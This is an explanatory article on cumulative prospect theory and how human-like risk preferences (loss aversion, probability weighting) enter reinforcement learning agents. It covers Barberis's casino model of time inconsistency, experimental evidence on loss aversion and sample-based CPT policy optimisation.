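# Prospect Theory and Human-Like Risk Preferences in Reinforcement Learning

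## What prospect theory says and what a reinforcement learning agent maximises

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also weight rare extreme outcomes by more than their probability.

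Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In its standard form, it ranks risky courses of action only by their average result. People do not choose that way, yet they write the objectives, supply much of the training data and are affected by what the program does. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, therefore often comes up in reinforcement learning.

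### The agent and its return

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes the choices. At each step it is in some state (a position on a board, the queues at a road junction, the money left in an account) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on the past. Because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance, one policy produces a distribution of returns. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest mean return, called the expected return.

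Searching all policies directly would be hopeless in most problems, since their number explodes with the length of the episode. The Bellman equation breaks the search into single steps. It defines the value V of a state *s* by the reward *r* that comes next and the value of the state *s′* that follows:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\beta\,V(s')\,\big]$$

Here *a* ranges over the available actions, 𝔼 is the average over chance outcomes, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows V only needs to look one step ahead and take the action with the largest bracketed value.

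Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an example small enough to work by hand. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of a system of states, actions and rewards.) The state is a stock of some resource. A safe action adds 1 to it. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 with probability 0.35, for an average gain of 5.1. If β is 0.95 and the stock is so large that running out is no concern, always playing safe is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and always gambling is worth 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102. The value of 102 satisfies the Bellman equation, since 5.1 + 0.95 × 102 = 102, so the agent should gamble every time.

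An agent rarely knows the probabilities in advance. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods for dealing with this, estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts the estimate slightly after every reward. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly to raise the return. Both kinds normally maximise the mean return, so a policy that returns 5 every time is exactly as good as one that returns 1,005 or −995 on the toss of a coin. Economists call such an agent risk neutral.

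When nobody can write down a suitable reward, designers may train the agent on preference feedback, meaning human judgements of which output is better or whether an output is good. They may instead give it demonstrations, which are records of people doing the task, so that it can imitate the behaviour or infer a goal from it.

### The CPT value of a gamble

The revised theory of 1992 goes by the name cumulative prospect theory, or CPT. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, keep the general shape of an expected value, a sum over outcomes, and change both things that go into it. A value function *v* replaces the amounts, and decision weights π replace the probabilities:

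$$\text{CPT value}=\sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i)$$

The amounts *x* are changes from a reference point, the level above which an outcome counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss. In expected utility, the older economic theory, a person instead evaluates total wealth after the gamble. The reference point is often what the person has now, but Tversky and Kahneman offer no formal rule for finding it, so anyone who builds the theory into a machine has to choose a reference point.

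For the value function they propose a power curve on each side of the reference point:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

An exponent α below 1 makes the curve flatten as gains or losses grow, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. This tends to make people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but a gamble to a sure loss, because losing a second hundred hurts less than losing the first. The coefficient λ makes the curve steeper for losses and measures loss aversion.

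The weights come from a second curve, which takes a probability *p* and returns a distorted one:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}$$

When δ equals 1, the curve is a straight line and probabilities are unchanged. When δ is below 1, the curve raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. A separate δ applies to losses.

CPT applies *w* to cumulative probabilities. For a gain, one takes the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing strictly better, puts each through *w*, and subtracts:

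$$\pi_i = w\big(P(\text{outcome}\ge x_i)\big)-w\big(P(\text{outcome}>x_i)\big)\qquad (x_i\ge 0)$$

The same rule applies to losses, with "at least that badly" and "strictly worse" replacing the wording for gains. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with a die: an even number wins that many dollars and an odd number loses that many. Every face has probability 0.167, but with their parameter estimates the 6 gets a weight of 0.24, the 4 gets 0.10 and the 2 gets 0.08. Among the losses, the 5 gets 0.23, the 3 gets 0.12 and the 1 gets 0.10. The curve gives extra weight to the best and worst results at the expense of the ones in between, whatever their individual probabilities.

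The 1979 version of prospect theory applied the weighting curve to each probability separately, which causes errors when there are many outcomes. For example, a gamble might offer ten prizes between 90 and 99 dollars, each with a 10% chance. The curve turns 10% into about 18.6%, so the ten weights add up to 1.86, and the theory values the gamble well above a certain 100 dollars, even though 100 dollars is more than any of the prizes. This violates stochastic dominance. Weighting cumulative probabilities instead prevents the problem, because the weights on a set of gains can then never add up to more than one. A learning agent's return can have thousands of different values, so the cumulative version is nearly essential for reinforcement learning.

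### Where the numbers come from

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters that nearly everyone uses from an experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven more closely spaced amounts narrowed the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest rejected as the student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student values as much as the gamble. The students received a flat $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman justified this by saying that paying by results had made little difference in comparable studies.

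They fitted the curves to each student separately and reported median values of α = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The raw answers show a pattern even without curve fitting. These are the median answers for gambles on 100 dollars.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win 100 | +5 | +14 | risk seeking |
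| 95% chance to win 100 | +95 | +78 | risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose 100 | −5 | −8 | risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose 100 | −95 | −84 | risk seeking |

Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. No single curve over wealth that bends one way throughout can reproduce this.

### A coin toss, a lottery ticket and an insurance policy

Suppose someone offers a 50:50 bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100. The expected value is +5, and an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, cites widespread aversion to exactly this bet as the thing loss aversion is meant to capture. With the 1992 estimates, the gain of 110 has a value of 110^0.88 ≈ 62.6, and the loss of 100 has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5. The weights on the two halves are 0.421 and 0.454. (They need not add up to one, since gains and losses go through separate curves.)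 The result is

$$0.421\times 62.6-0.454\times 129.5\approx -32$$

The bet is about as bad as a certain loss of 21 dollars, almost entirely because of loss aversion. With λ set to 1 and everything else unchanged, its value is about +0.2, and the person would be nearly indifferent.

Diminishing returns to money cannot replace λ here. A person with 10,000 dollars and the logarithmic utility for wealth common in textbooks would accept the bet, because the logarithm is almost linear over so small a range.

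The fitted curves are only approximate, however. They imply that a gain has to reach about 274 dollars to make up for an even chance of losing 100, but when Tversky and Kahneman asked the students directly, the median answer was 202 dollars.

CPT gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of about 5.5%, more than five times its probability, and a 99% chance a weight of only about 91%. Barberis gives the classic pair of choices: people typically prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 dollars to a sure 5 dollars, but they prefer losing 5 dollars for sure to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Each gamble has the same expected value as its sure alternative. CPT gives the win a weight of about 1.4%, which makes the chance worth about 41 dollars. A person with these preferences would buy the ticket for 5 dollars, even though the price counts as a loss and loss aversion more than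 doubles its effect. They would still buy it if the organiser kept half the money and the prize were 2,500 dollars. The small chance of a large loss is as bad as a certain loss of about 22 dollars, so the same person would pay up to four times the expected damage for insurance.

That is how one person can buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, which a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would never do at those prices. However, the curve is least reliable at its low end. Tversky and Kahneman consider their formula reliable only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The 5.5% figure is therefore an extrapolation, and the 1.4% figure extrapolates even further.

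Barberis also stresses that the weights are not mistaken beliefs. The buyer of the ticket knows that the chance is exactly one in a thousand, and the weight is how much that chance counts in the decision. An agent can therefore have a perfect model of its environment and still weight probabilities in this way. There is a separate dispute over whether people do this out of genuine preference or because complicated choices lead them into error, which matters to anybody who chooses on another person's behalf.

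### How well the human evidence stands

The qualitative patterns have held up. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. Pooled over countries, 94% of the questions gave the original result, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions on which Kahneman and Tversky had built their argument. The effects were smaller than in 1979 in 77% of the measurements. The weakest was the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk among gains to seeking it among losses. One of the comparisons meant to show this switch gave the original result in only 16% of the countries, apparently because respondents had no clear preference in either version of the question.

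Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of choices. That figure is generous because every choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The share that only prospect theory explains is 47%. The study did not test how strong loss aversion is.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 sets of probability-weighting parameters from 166 papers. The average sensitivity to probability is 0.68, where 1 means that a person responds to probabilities in proportion. The researchers put the chance that a future study will find a value below 1 at 99.2%. However, the size of the estimates varies a great deal between studies. The best predictor of the estimates is how the experimenters asked the question, which should not matter if they were measuring a fixed preference.

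Imai and colleagues cover only experiments in which participants are told the probabilities. When people have to learn the odds by sampling, many studies find the opposite curve, with rare events given too little weight. A reinforcement learning agent nearly always has to learn the odds by sampling, which is a reason to be careful about applying the 1992 curve to it.

Loss aversion is more contested. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The well-known estimate of 2.25 is slightly above that interval. Few of the study features they recorded were associated with much higher or lower estimates.

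Earlier studies, mostly of students, found that 70 to 90% of participants were loss averse, but that share may not hold for the general population. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) measured attitudes to losses in three surveys representative of the United States population, with 3,000 people in all and real incentives. About half the respondents were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that contained a loss and had a negative expected value. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain the higher share in studies of students.

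Another objection is that λ depends on which gambles the experimenter offers. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, start from the idea that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen. If losses run up to 20 dollars and gains up to 40, a loss of 10 and a gain of 20 are both halfway up their ranges, so they should feel equally large. That alone would produce a λ of 2. They had online participants accept or reject 64 coin-toss gambles, and varied the ranges between groups. The median λ was 1.79 with gains up to 40 and losses up to 20, 1.00 with both up to 20, and 0.88 with gains up to 20 and losses up to 40. A laboratory version that paid out one of the gambles at a tenth of its face value gave 1.81 when the range of gains was larger and 0.93 when the range of losses was larger.

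Each group answered a different set of gambles, and André and De Langhe (2021) argue that the result is an artefact of how the estimates were produced, not evidence that loss aversion disappears or reverses. A reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, maintains that the range changes which gambles people accept, but adds that λ, the standard measure of loss aversion, is unreliable. This is a partial retreat from the original interpretation.

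Other critics go further. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 against any universal two-to-one ratio between losses and gains. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) reviews this line of criticism and finds that inertia explains much of the evidence equally well, and that loss aversion over risky bets requires material stakes. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants, once gains and losses were symmetric (listed under FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* in an online atlas of replications). Chen cites Yechiam and Zeif's 2025 re-analysis of the pooled studies, *Loss aversion is not robust*, for the finding that estimates of λ depend on the range of gains and losses on offer. In contrast, *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports significant loss aversion at both small and large stakes, but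 with a λ of only 1.25 to 1.45.

On balance, people in experiments tend to weight losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of between 1.2 and 2 that varies with the sample and the gambles offered. A designer who sets this factor to 2.25 in an agent's objective is using the median estimate from 25 graduate students in California. That may be a workable convention, but it is a weak basis for saying that the agent behaves like people in general.

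### Three ways into an agent

A designer can give a learning agent attitudes like these by writing them into its objective. The designer may replace the expected return with the CPT value of the return, or transform every reward and probability at each step.

Risk preferences can also arise from the learning rule or the environment without being designed in. Chen's agent has no loss aversion or probability weighting in its objective, yet its best policy near ruin is sometimes more cautious and sometimes more reckless than the immediate odds would warrant.

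Or the agent picks them up from people, whose demonstrations and preference feedback carry their attitudes to risk along with everything else.

Adding decision weights to the agent's objective conflicts with the Bellman equation, although it looks like the most straightforward approach. The equation works because an average can be computed one step at a time. A decision weight depends on how probable an outcome looks from the agent's current state, so it changes during the episode, and a plan that had the highest CPT value at the start may no longer have it halfway through.

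## A gambler who abandons the plan: time inconsistency in a model casino

Time inconsistency means that the plan that looks best now stops looking best later, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Barberis studied it in a model casino small enough for a computer to check every plan. The casino offers a 50:50 bet to win or lose 10 dollars, up to five times in an evening, and the gambler may leave before any bet. The gambler wants to maximize the CPT value of the evening's total win or loss. The reference point stays fixed at the gambler's wealth on arrival.

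The calculations below use one of Barberis's parameter settings, α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, with the same δ for gains and losses. This gambler is less loss averse than the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment and distorts probabilities more.

### Why the gambler goes in

A single bet is unattractive, with a CPT value of 0.354 × 8.9 − 0.354 × 1.5 × 8.9 ≈ −1.6, where 8.9 is the value of gaining 10 dollars and 0.354 is the weight of an even chance. With five bets, however, the gambler can choose when to stop, which changes the distribution of the final result. The best plan is to leave after losing the first bet or if later winnings fall back to zero, and otherwise to play all five bets.

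| Final result | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 1/32 (3.1%) | 13.1% |
| +30 | 3/32 (9.4%) | 8.2% |
| +10 | 2/32 (6.3%) | 3.0% |
| 0 | 10/32 (31.3%) | none needed, since the value is 0 |
| −10 | 16/32 (50%) | 35.4% |

The average result is zero, as it is for every way of playing this game. But CPT weights the chance of winning 50 dollars at four times its probability, and the plan has a CPT value of about +3.0. Much like a lottery ticket, the plan offers a likely small loss and an unlikely large win.

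A gambler with the median human parameter estimates does not enter this casino, because five bets are too few to overcome the gambler's loss aversion. Barberis proves that the same gambler would enter if the casino offered 26 bets.

### Forty dollars ahead

Suppose the gambler enters and wins four times in a row. The plan is to play the fifth bet, and at the door that made sense, because five straight wins had a probability of 1/32 and CPT overweights rare gains. Now the chance of reaching 50 dollars is 1/2, and CPT underweights even chances. The gambler leaves with the 40 dollars if

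$$v(40)\ \ge\ w(\tfrac12)\,v(50)+\big(1-w(\tfrac12)\big)\,v(30)$$

which rearranges to

$$v(40)-v(30)\ \ge\ w(\tfrac12)\,\big(v(50)-v(30)\big)$$

Here the value of leaving is 33.3 and the value of playing is 30.9, so the gambler leaves. The last bet is worth about as much as a certain 37 dollars. Leaving is worth more than playing for every α and δ between 0 and 1. The value curve flattens, so the step from 30 to 40 dollars covers at least half of the rise in value from 30 to 50, and w(½) is always less than a half.

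Losing produces the opposite change of mind. The gambler plans to leave after losing the first bet. After that loss, however, leaving has a value of −13.4, while playing one more bet and then leaving has a value of −9.1, because it offers an even chance of getting back to zero. The same holds at 40 dollars down, where leaving has a value of −49.9 and playing the last bet has a value of −46.3. Loss aversion does not restrain the gambler here because every possible result is zero or a loss, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

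The gambler therefore does roughly the reverse of the plan, stopping after some gains and playing on to the end when losing.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

The decision at 40 dollars ahead has two different values, depending on when the gambler evaluates it.

| What the gambler does when 40 dollars ahead | CPT value of the whole plan, at the door | CPT value once 40 dollars ahead |
|---|---|---|
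| Plays the last bet | 3.0 | 30.9 |
| Leaves | 2.3 | 33.3 |

An agent that maximises expected return never faces this conflict. By the tower property, its average return from the start equals the average of its expected returns from the possible next states. Improving what the agent does in any later state can therefore never lower the average return from the start, and the Bellman equation depends on this.

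Decision weights do not have the tower property. The last bet's contribution to the plan's value at the door depends on how likely the gambler was to get that far and on which other results were possible. No single value for the state "40 dollars ahead, one bet left" can therefore be right both at the door and when the gambler reaches that state. The best plan at the door can include an action that is not best in the state where the gambler takes it, and an algorithm that works backwards from the last bet will miss that plan.

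Barberis therefore had a computer try every plan, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of bets grows. When Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) repeated the search on a desktop computer in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, it took 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated 300 days for eight. They instead searched for the best distribution of final winnings that some stopping rule can produce, then worked out that rule. The number of constraints in this method grows only in proportion to the number of bets, and they report results for up to 20.

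### A moving reference point is a different problem

People may also change their minds because their reference point moves. A gambler who is 40 dollars ahead may start to think of the money as their own, so losing the next bet feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. Strub and Li (2020), in *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment*, study investors who do not foresee such shifts.

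The reference point in Barberis's casino never moves, and the inconsistency comes entirely from probability weighting. When δ is 1, the objective is the average of *v* over final winnings, so the tower property holds and the gambler keeps to the plan. A moving reference point can upset a plan even without weighting, and it can push behaviour the other way. A gambler who is 40 dollars down and has accepted the loss compares a fresh gain of 10 with a fresh loss of 10, and loss aversion is then a reason to leave. The same gambler keeps playing if the reference point is still their wealth on entering the casino. Anyone who builds an agent on CPT has to deal with the two problems separately, because keeping the reference point constant solves only one of them.

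### Naive, committed and sophisticated gamblers

How a gambler responds to the inconsistency depends on whether they foresee it and whether they can commit to a plan. Barberis compares three agents over 8,000 parameter combinations, using 20 values each of α from 0 to 1, δ from 0.3 to 1 and λ from 1 to 4.

The naive agent does not foresee its change of mind. It enters the casino for 1,813 of the combinations. For 1,021 of these it plans to leave early when losing, and for the other 792 it plans to leave early when winning. Once inside, it behaves much the same way in all 1,813 cases, leaving after gains and playing on after losses. This is roughly the opposite of its plan in the 1,021 cases.

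The committed agent solves the same problem at the door, so it enters for the same 1,813 combinations, but it keeps to its plan. Barberis suggests that real gamblers do this by bringing little cash and leaving their bank card at home. Gamblers have no equally obvious way to make themselves keep playing when ahead, but that conflict is milder because the plan and the later preference differ in only a few situations.

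The sophisticated agent foresees the change but cannot prevent it. It works backwards from the last bet, taking its own later choices as given. It would keep gambling after losses and stop after gains, which creates a small chance of a large loss that CPT overweights. It enters for only 753 parameter combinations, all far from the median human estimates.

These counts are shares of the 8,000 combinations in the grid, many of which describe hardly anyone, so they don't estimate shares of a population. Comparing the agents is more informative. Barberis measures the loss from naivety by making the casino slightly unfair, with a winning probability of 0.465. The plan the agent chooses on entering then loses $1.43 on average, but the naive agent's actual play loses $2.57.

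### A gambler who never stops, and the coin that can stop them

Barberis's naive gambler has to leave after the fifth bet. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, removed the deadline and let winnings move continuously, so the gambler can build bets of any size and shape by choosing when to stop. They proved that a naive CPT gambler then never stops, even when unfavourable odds mean playing until bankruptcy.

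Their proof first shows that if probability weighting is strong enough relative to loss aversion, then at any level of wealth the agent prefers some small gamble with a rare large win and a likely small loss to no gamble, even if it loses money on average. With the 1992 estimates, the chance of winning such a gamble can be as high as 7.2%. The agent can construct one by planning to stop after a slight fall and to continue until a substantial rise. When the slight fall comes, the agent makes a new plan of the same kind from the lower level instead of stopping. The result holds wherever the reference point lies.

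This does not happen with the five even bets because the gambler runs out of ways to build a lopsided gamble as the deadline approaches. A deadline no longer prevents it if each bet is already lopsided. Ebert and Strack replace the even bets with bets on a single number in French roulette, which win one time in 37. With these bets, a naive agent with the 1992 estimates plays until the deadline, however many rounds there are.

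Ebert and Strack consider these predictions too extreme to be realistic and treat them as a problem for combining probability weighting with naivety. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017) replied in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context* that the result depends on preventing the gambler from randomizing, for example by tossing a coin.

Under expected utility, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to play has a value halfway between those of playing and leaving. Under CPT it can be worth more than either. For example, a gambler with the 1992 estimates whose reference point is current wealth values a one-dollar bet on a single roulette number, which pays 35 dollars, at about +0.16. If the gambler first tosses a fair coin, betting on heads and going home on tails, the value is about +0.49. The value rises because halving the chance of winning lowers its weight by less than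 a third, from 9.5% to 6.5%, while halving the chance of losing cuts its weight by half, from 90% to 45%.

Ebert and Strack show that some plan is always better than stopping, but when plans can include coin tosses, the best plan may itself include a chance of stopping at once. Tse's (2016) doctoral thesis works through cases where this happens when the gambler's wealth is at the reference point or well above it. The conclusion is only that a naive gambler may stop, and it assumes that the gambler follows the result of the coin toss, which takes a small commitment.

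Hu and colleagues point out that both results depend on arbitrarily small bets. In a casino with a fixed stake and up to 20 rounds, they let gamblers toss a coin to decide whether to stop, and still found that a naive gambler who enters never stops while losing.

*Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* proves that a committed agent can also strictly improve on the plans that Barberis computed, either by tossing a coin or by taking the order of past wins and losses into account. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where the agent can see the full state, there is an optimal policy that needs neither.

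### Traders who move their own limits

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, looked for the predicted reversal in the records of an online brokerage with 187,521 traders, most of them betting on currencies with borrowed money. When opening a position, every trader had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. Traders could change these limits later or close the position by hand, so the records include both what they planned and what they did.

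When opening a position, 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32% most often did the reverse, and 22% mostly kept the brokerage's default of equal distances. After a loss, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and after a gain they most often closed the position before it reached the gain limit. Counting borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points further away than the loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points further away than the gain limit.

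Traders may have been overconfident, or may have learned something between opening and closing a position. To rule out these explanations, Heimer and colleagues ran an experiment with 295 people recruited online, who could invest 50 cents at even odds of doubling or losing it. One group could invest once. Another could invest up to 26 times, deciding after each result whether to continue. A third group also had up to 26 rounds but had to set a gain limit and a loss limit beforehand, and could not change them.

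In the group with binding limits, 95% took the first bet, compared with 82% of those who decided as they went. Among those offered only one bet, the share was at least 20 percentage points lower still. Of the people who entered with binding limits, 84% had set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and the limits averaged $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. Those who decided as they went did the opposite, and over rounds 2 to 6 they were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to still be playing if they had lost the first bet than if they had won it. The gap shrank in later rounds and was no longer statistically significant.

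The higher entry rate with binding limits suggests that some people foresee their own change of mind, but their foresight is limited. In a further experiment with 149 people, non-binding limits attracted about as many participants as binding ones, yet 80.7% of those who reached a non-binding limit went past it.

Heimer and colleagues tested several theories against these results, including expected utility, a preference for immediate rewards and a failure to foresee shifts in the reference point. CPT with a fixed reference point fitted best. This supports Barberis's account of the pattern but does not establish the parameter values. The experiment compared different groups of people and did not estimate α, δ and λ for each person.

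Heimer and colleagues also tried to find out whether the plan or the later choice is the mistake. They let 160 people play the first round, then asked for the most they would be willing to win or lose in total, counting the result so far. Asked this way, people kept to the pattern of the original plans whether they had just won or lost, setting a limit for gains about three times as large as their limit for losses. The researchers take the plan as the better guide to what people want. One change of wording is fairly weak evidence for that, but the result suggests that people chase losses partly because the last result holds their attention.

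### Replanning against a fixed policy

Whether a trained agent acts like a naive or a committed gambler depends on how it is designed. A designer can score a policy by the CPT value of whole episodes, measured from the starting state, adjust it until the score stops rising, and then freeze the policy to produce a committed agent. The policy needs the number of bets left and the winnings so far as inputs, and may also need a random number. When the agent is 40 dollars ahead with one bet left, it plays that bet because training chose the action for its effect on the CPT value at the start of the episode.

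Many systems instead replan at every step. They simulate possible futures from the current state, pick the best plan, carry out its first action and discard the rest. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) defines a naive agent this way. If the objective is expected return and the model of the environment is accurate, replanning does as well as following a fixed optimal policy. With a CPT objective, the two agents behave differently even if they have the same objective, model and parameters. In the casino, the agent with the fixed policy leaves after the first loss, while the replanning agent keeps gambling to win the money back.

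Even with a frozen policy, some time inconsistency can remain, depending on where episodes start. A trading agent whose episode lasts a day begins each morning with undistorted prospects and a fresh plan, so over a month it behaves partly like a naive agent. Continuing to train the agent while it runs has a similar effect if the training scores the rest of an episode as though it were a whole one.

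It is also debatable whether we should want the committed agent. Changing the plan later ignores risks that the gambler accepted and happened to survive, and economists have argued that such risks should still count. But someone who applies the agent's stated objective when it is 40 dollars ahead will find that it makes the worse choice. Barberis notes that the plan made at the door gives no weight to what the gambler will want later, and suggests that a model could give those later preferences some weight.

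A designer can also make a replanning agent sophisticated. Hu and Zhou let a naive agent observe what it actually does, then replan on the assumption that it will act the same way later. In a casino with *T* bets, the agent becomes sophisticated after at most *T* − 1 repetitions. In an example with five bets, α = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, this took two repetitions, and the agent already declined to enter after the first. The resulting policy is an equilibrium among the agent's present and future choices. Like a recursive objective, which applies the weighting at every step, this method makes step-by-step planning possible again. Neither method finds the policy with the highest CPT value as judged at the start.

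## Traffic lights trained on a prospect theory objective

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) gave the first general algorithm for training a committed agent on the CPT value of whole episodes without a model of the environment, and tested it on simulated traffic lights. K. Lin's 2013 doctoral thesis had already brought CPT into Markov decision processes, but it nested the transformation inside every step and assumed a known model. *Stochastic Optimization in a Cumulative Prospect Theory Framework* (Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2015 algorithm and repeated the traffic test. First-order methods have since followed, such as the one in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024).

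### The CPT value of a whole return

The return X of a policy can take a great many values, so the objective replaces the sum over outcomes with an integral:

$$C(X)=\int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(v^+(X)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(v^-(X)>z)\big)\,dz$$

Here v⁺ is the value of a gain and is zero for losses, while v⁻ is the size of a loss's value and is zero for gains. The first integral applies the weighting curve to the probability that v⁺ exceeds a threshold z and sums the results over all z from zero up. The second does the same for v⁻.

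Without distortion, this is the ordinary mean. If a policy returns 3 or 0 with equal probability, the chance of exceeding z is ½ for every z between 0 and 3, so the area under that line is 1.5. The 1992 weighting curve for gains lowers the line to 0.42 and the area to 1.26.

A CPT value can be infinite even when the mean is finite. Jie and colleagues give the example of a gain that exceeds z with probability 1/z² for every z above 1. Its mean is 2, but the weighting function p^(1/3) increases the probabilities of large gains so much that the CPT value is infinite. This cannot happen in an episode with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards.

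Jie and colleagues searched a set of normal distributions to show that the CPT value and the mean can favour different choices. The distribution with the highest mean had a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 2, while the one with the highest CPT value had a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 6. However, they set λ to 0.25 in this example, so losses counted for a quarter as much as gains. With the usual λ of 2.25, the wider distribution has a negative CPT value and ranks below the other.

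### Estimating the value from samples

The agent does not have access to the distribution of its return and can only sample from it by running the policy. It can estimate the mean with a running average, without storing individual returns. A running average is not enough to estimate a CPT value, because the weight of each return depends on its rank among all the others.

Suppose five episodes give returns of 10, −20, 40, 5 and −5, with a reference point of zero. The estimator sorts the returns from worst to best, assigns each a probability of one fifth and calculates its decision weight with the usual CPT rule. These are the results with the 1992 parameters.

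| Return | Value | Decision weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −31.4 | w⁻(1/5) − w⁻(0) = 0.257 | −8.07 |
| −5 | −9.3 | w⁻(2/5) − w⁻(1/5) = 0.135 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 4.1 | w⁺(3/5) − w⁺(2/5) = 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 7.6 | w⁺(2/5) − w⁺(1/5) = 0.109 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 25.7 | w⁺(1/5) − w⁺(0) = 0.261 | 6.70 |

The products add up to about −1.4, although the mean return is +6. Five returns of exactly 6 would have the same mean and a CPT value of +4.8.

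If a sixth episode returns 100, the return of 40 is no longer the best, and its weight drops from 0.26 to 0.10. A new return changes the weights of the earlier ones, so the agent has to keep the whole batch.

The 2015 version of the formula left out the last term, so it gave the best return no weight. On the five returns above, it would produce −6.9. The journal version includes that term, though leaving it out makes little difference in a batch of thousands of returns.

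### How fast the error shrinks

With *n* samples, the error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Jie and colleagues prove that their estimator does as well if the weighting curve has a bounded slope. Otherwise the rate depends on an exponent *h* between 0 and 1, the largest for which some constant H satisfies

$$|w(p)-w(q)|\le H\,|p-q|^{h}$$

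for all probabilities p and q. The guaranteed error then shrinks like 1/n^(h/2). The 1992 curve for gains behaves like p^0.61 near zero, where its slope has no upper limit, so *h* is 0.61. Halving the guaranteed error takes nearly ten times as many samples, and reducing it tenfold takes about 1,900 times as many instead of 100.

Jie and colleagues also prove that no estimator can beat this rate on all curves with a given *h*. But the curve in their proof is infinitely steep at a probability of one half, whereas the 1992 curves are infinitely steep only at 0 and 1, so the bound does not show that the human curve needs as many samples as the worst case. When the return has only a few possible values, they recover the ordinary rate, because the only slopes that matter are those at the cumulative probabilities that occur.

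Small batches also produce a systematic error. A batch of one return gives that return a weight of *w*(1) = 1, so averaging many such estimates yields the mean of *v* with no probability weighting. Larger batches shrink this error, but averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove it.

### Moving uphill with two comparisons

The optimiser has to find out which way to adjust each of the policy's parameters. This objective has no Bellman equation because, as with the casino gambler, the plan that is best at the start may not be best later. Prashanth and colleagues therefore used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method developed by the mathematician James Spall.

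Testing the parameters one at a time would take two measurements for each. According to Spall's description of SPSA, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *A Method for System Optimization*, SPSA makes two measurements per step however many parameters there are. For every parameter it tosses a coin to choose a sign Δᵢ of +1 or −1, then moves all the parameters by a small distance *c* in the chosen directions. It estimates the CPT value there and at the mirror-image point, and computes

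$$\text{slope}_i\approx\frac{\hat C(\theta+c\,\Delta)-\hat C(\theta-c\,\Delta)}{2\,c\,\Delta_i}$$

where θ is the list of parameters. It then moves each parameter a little way up its estimated slope.

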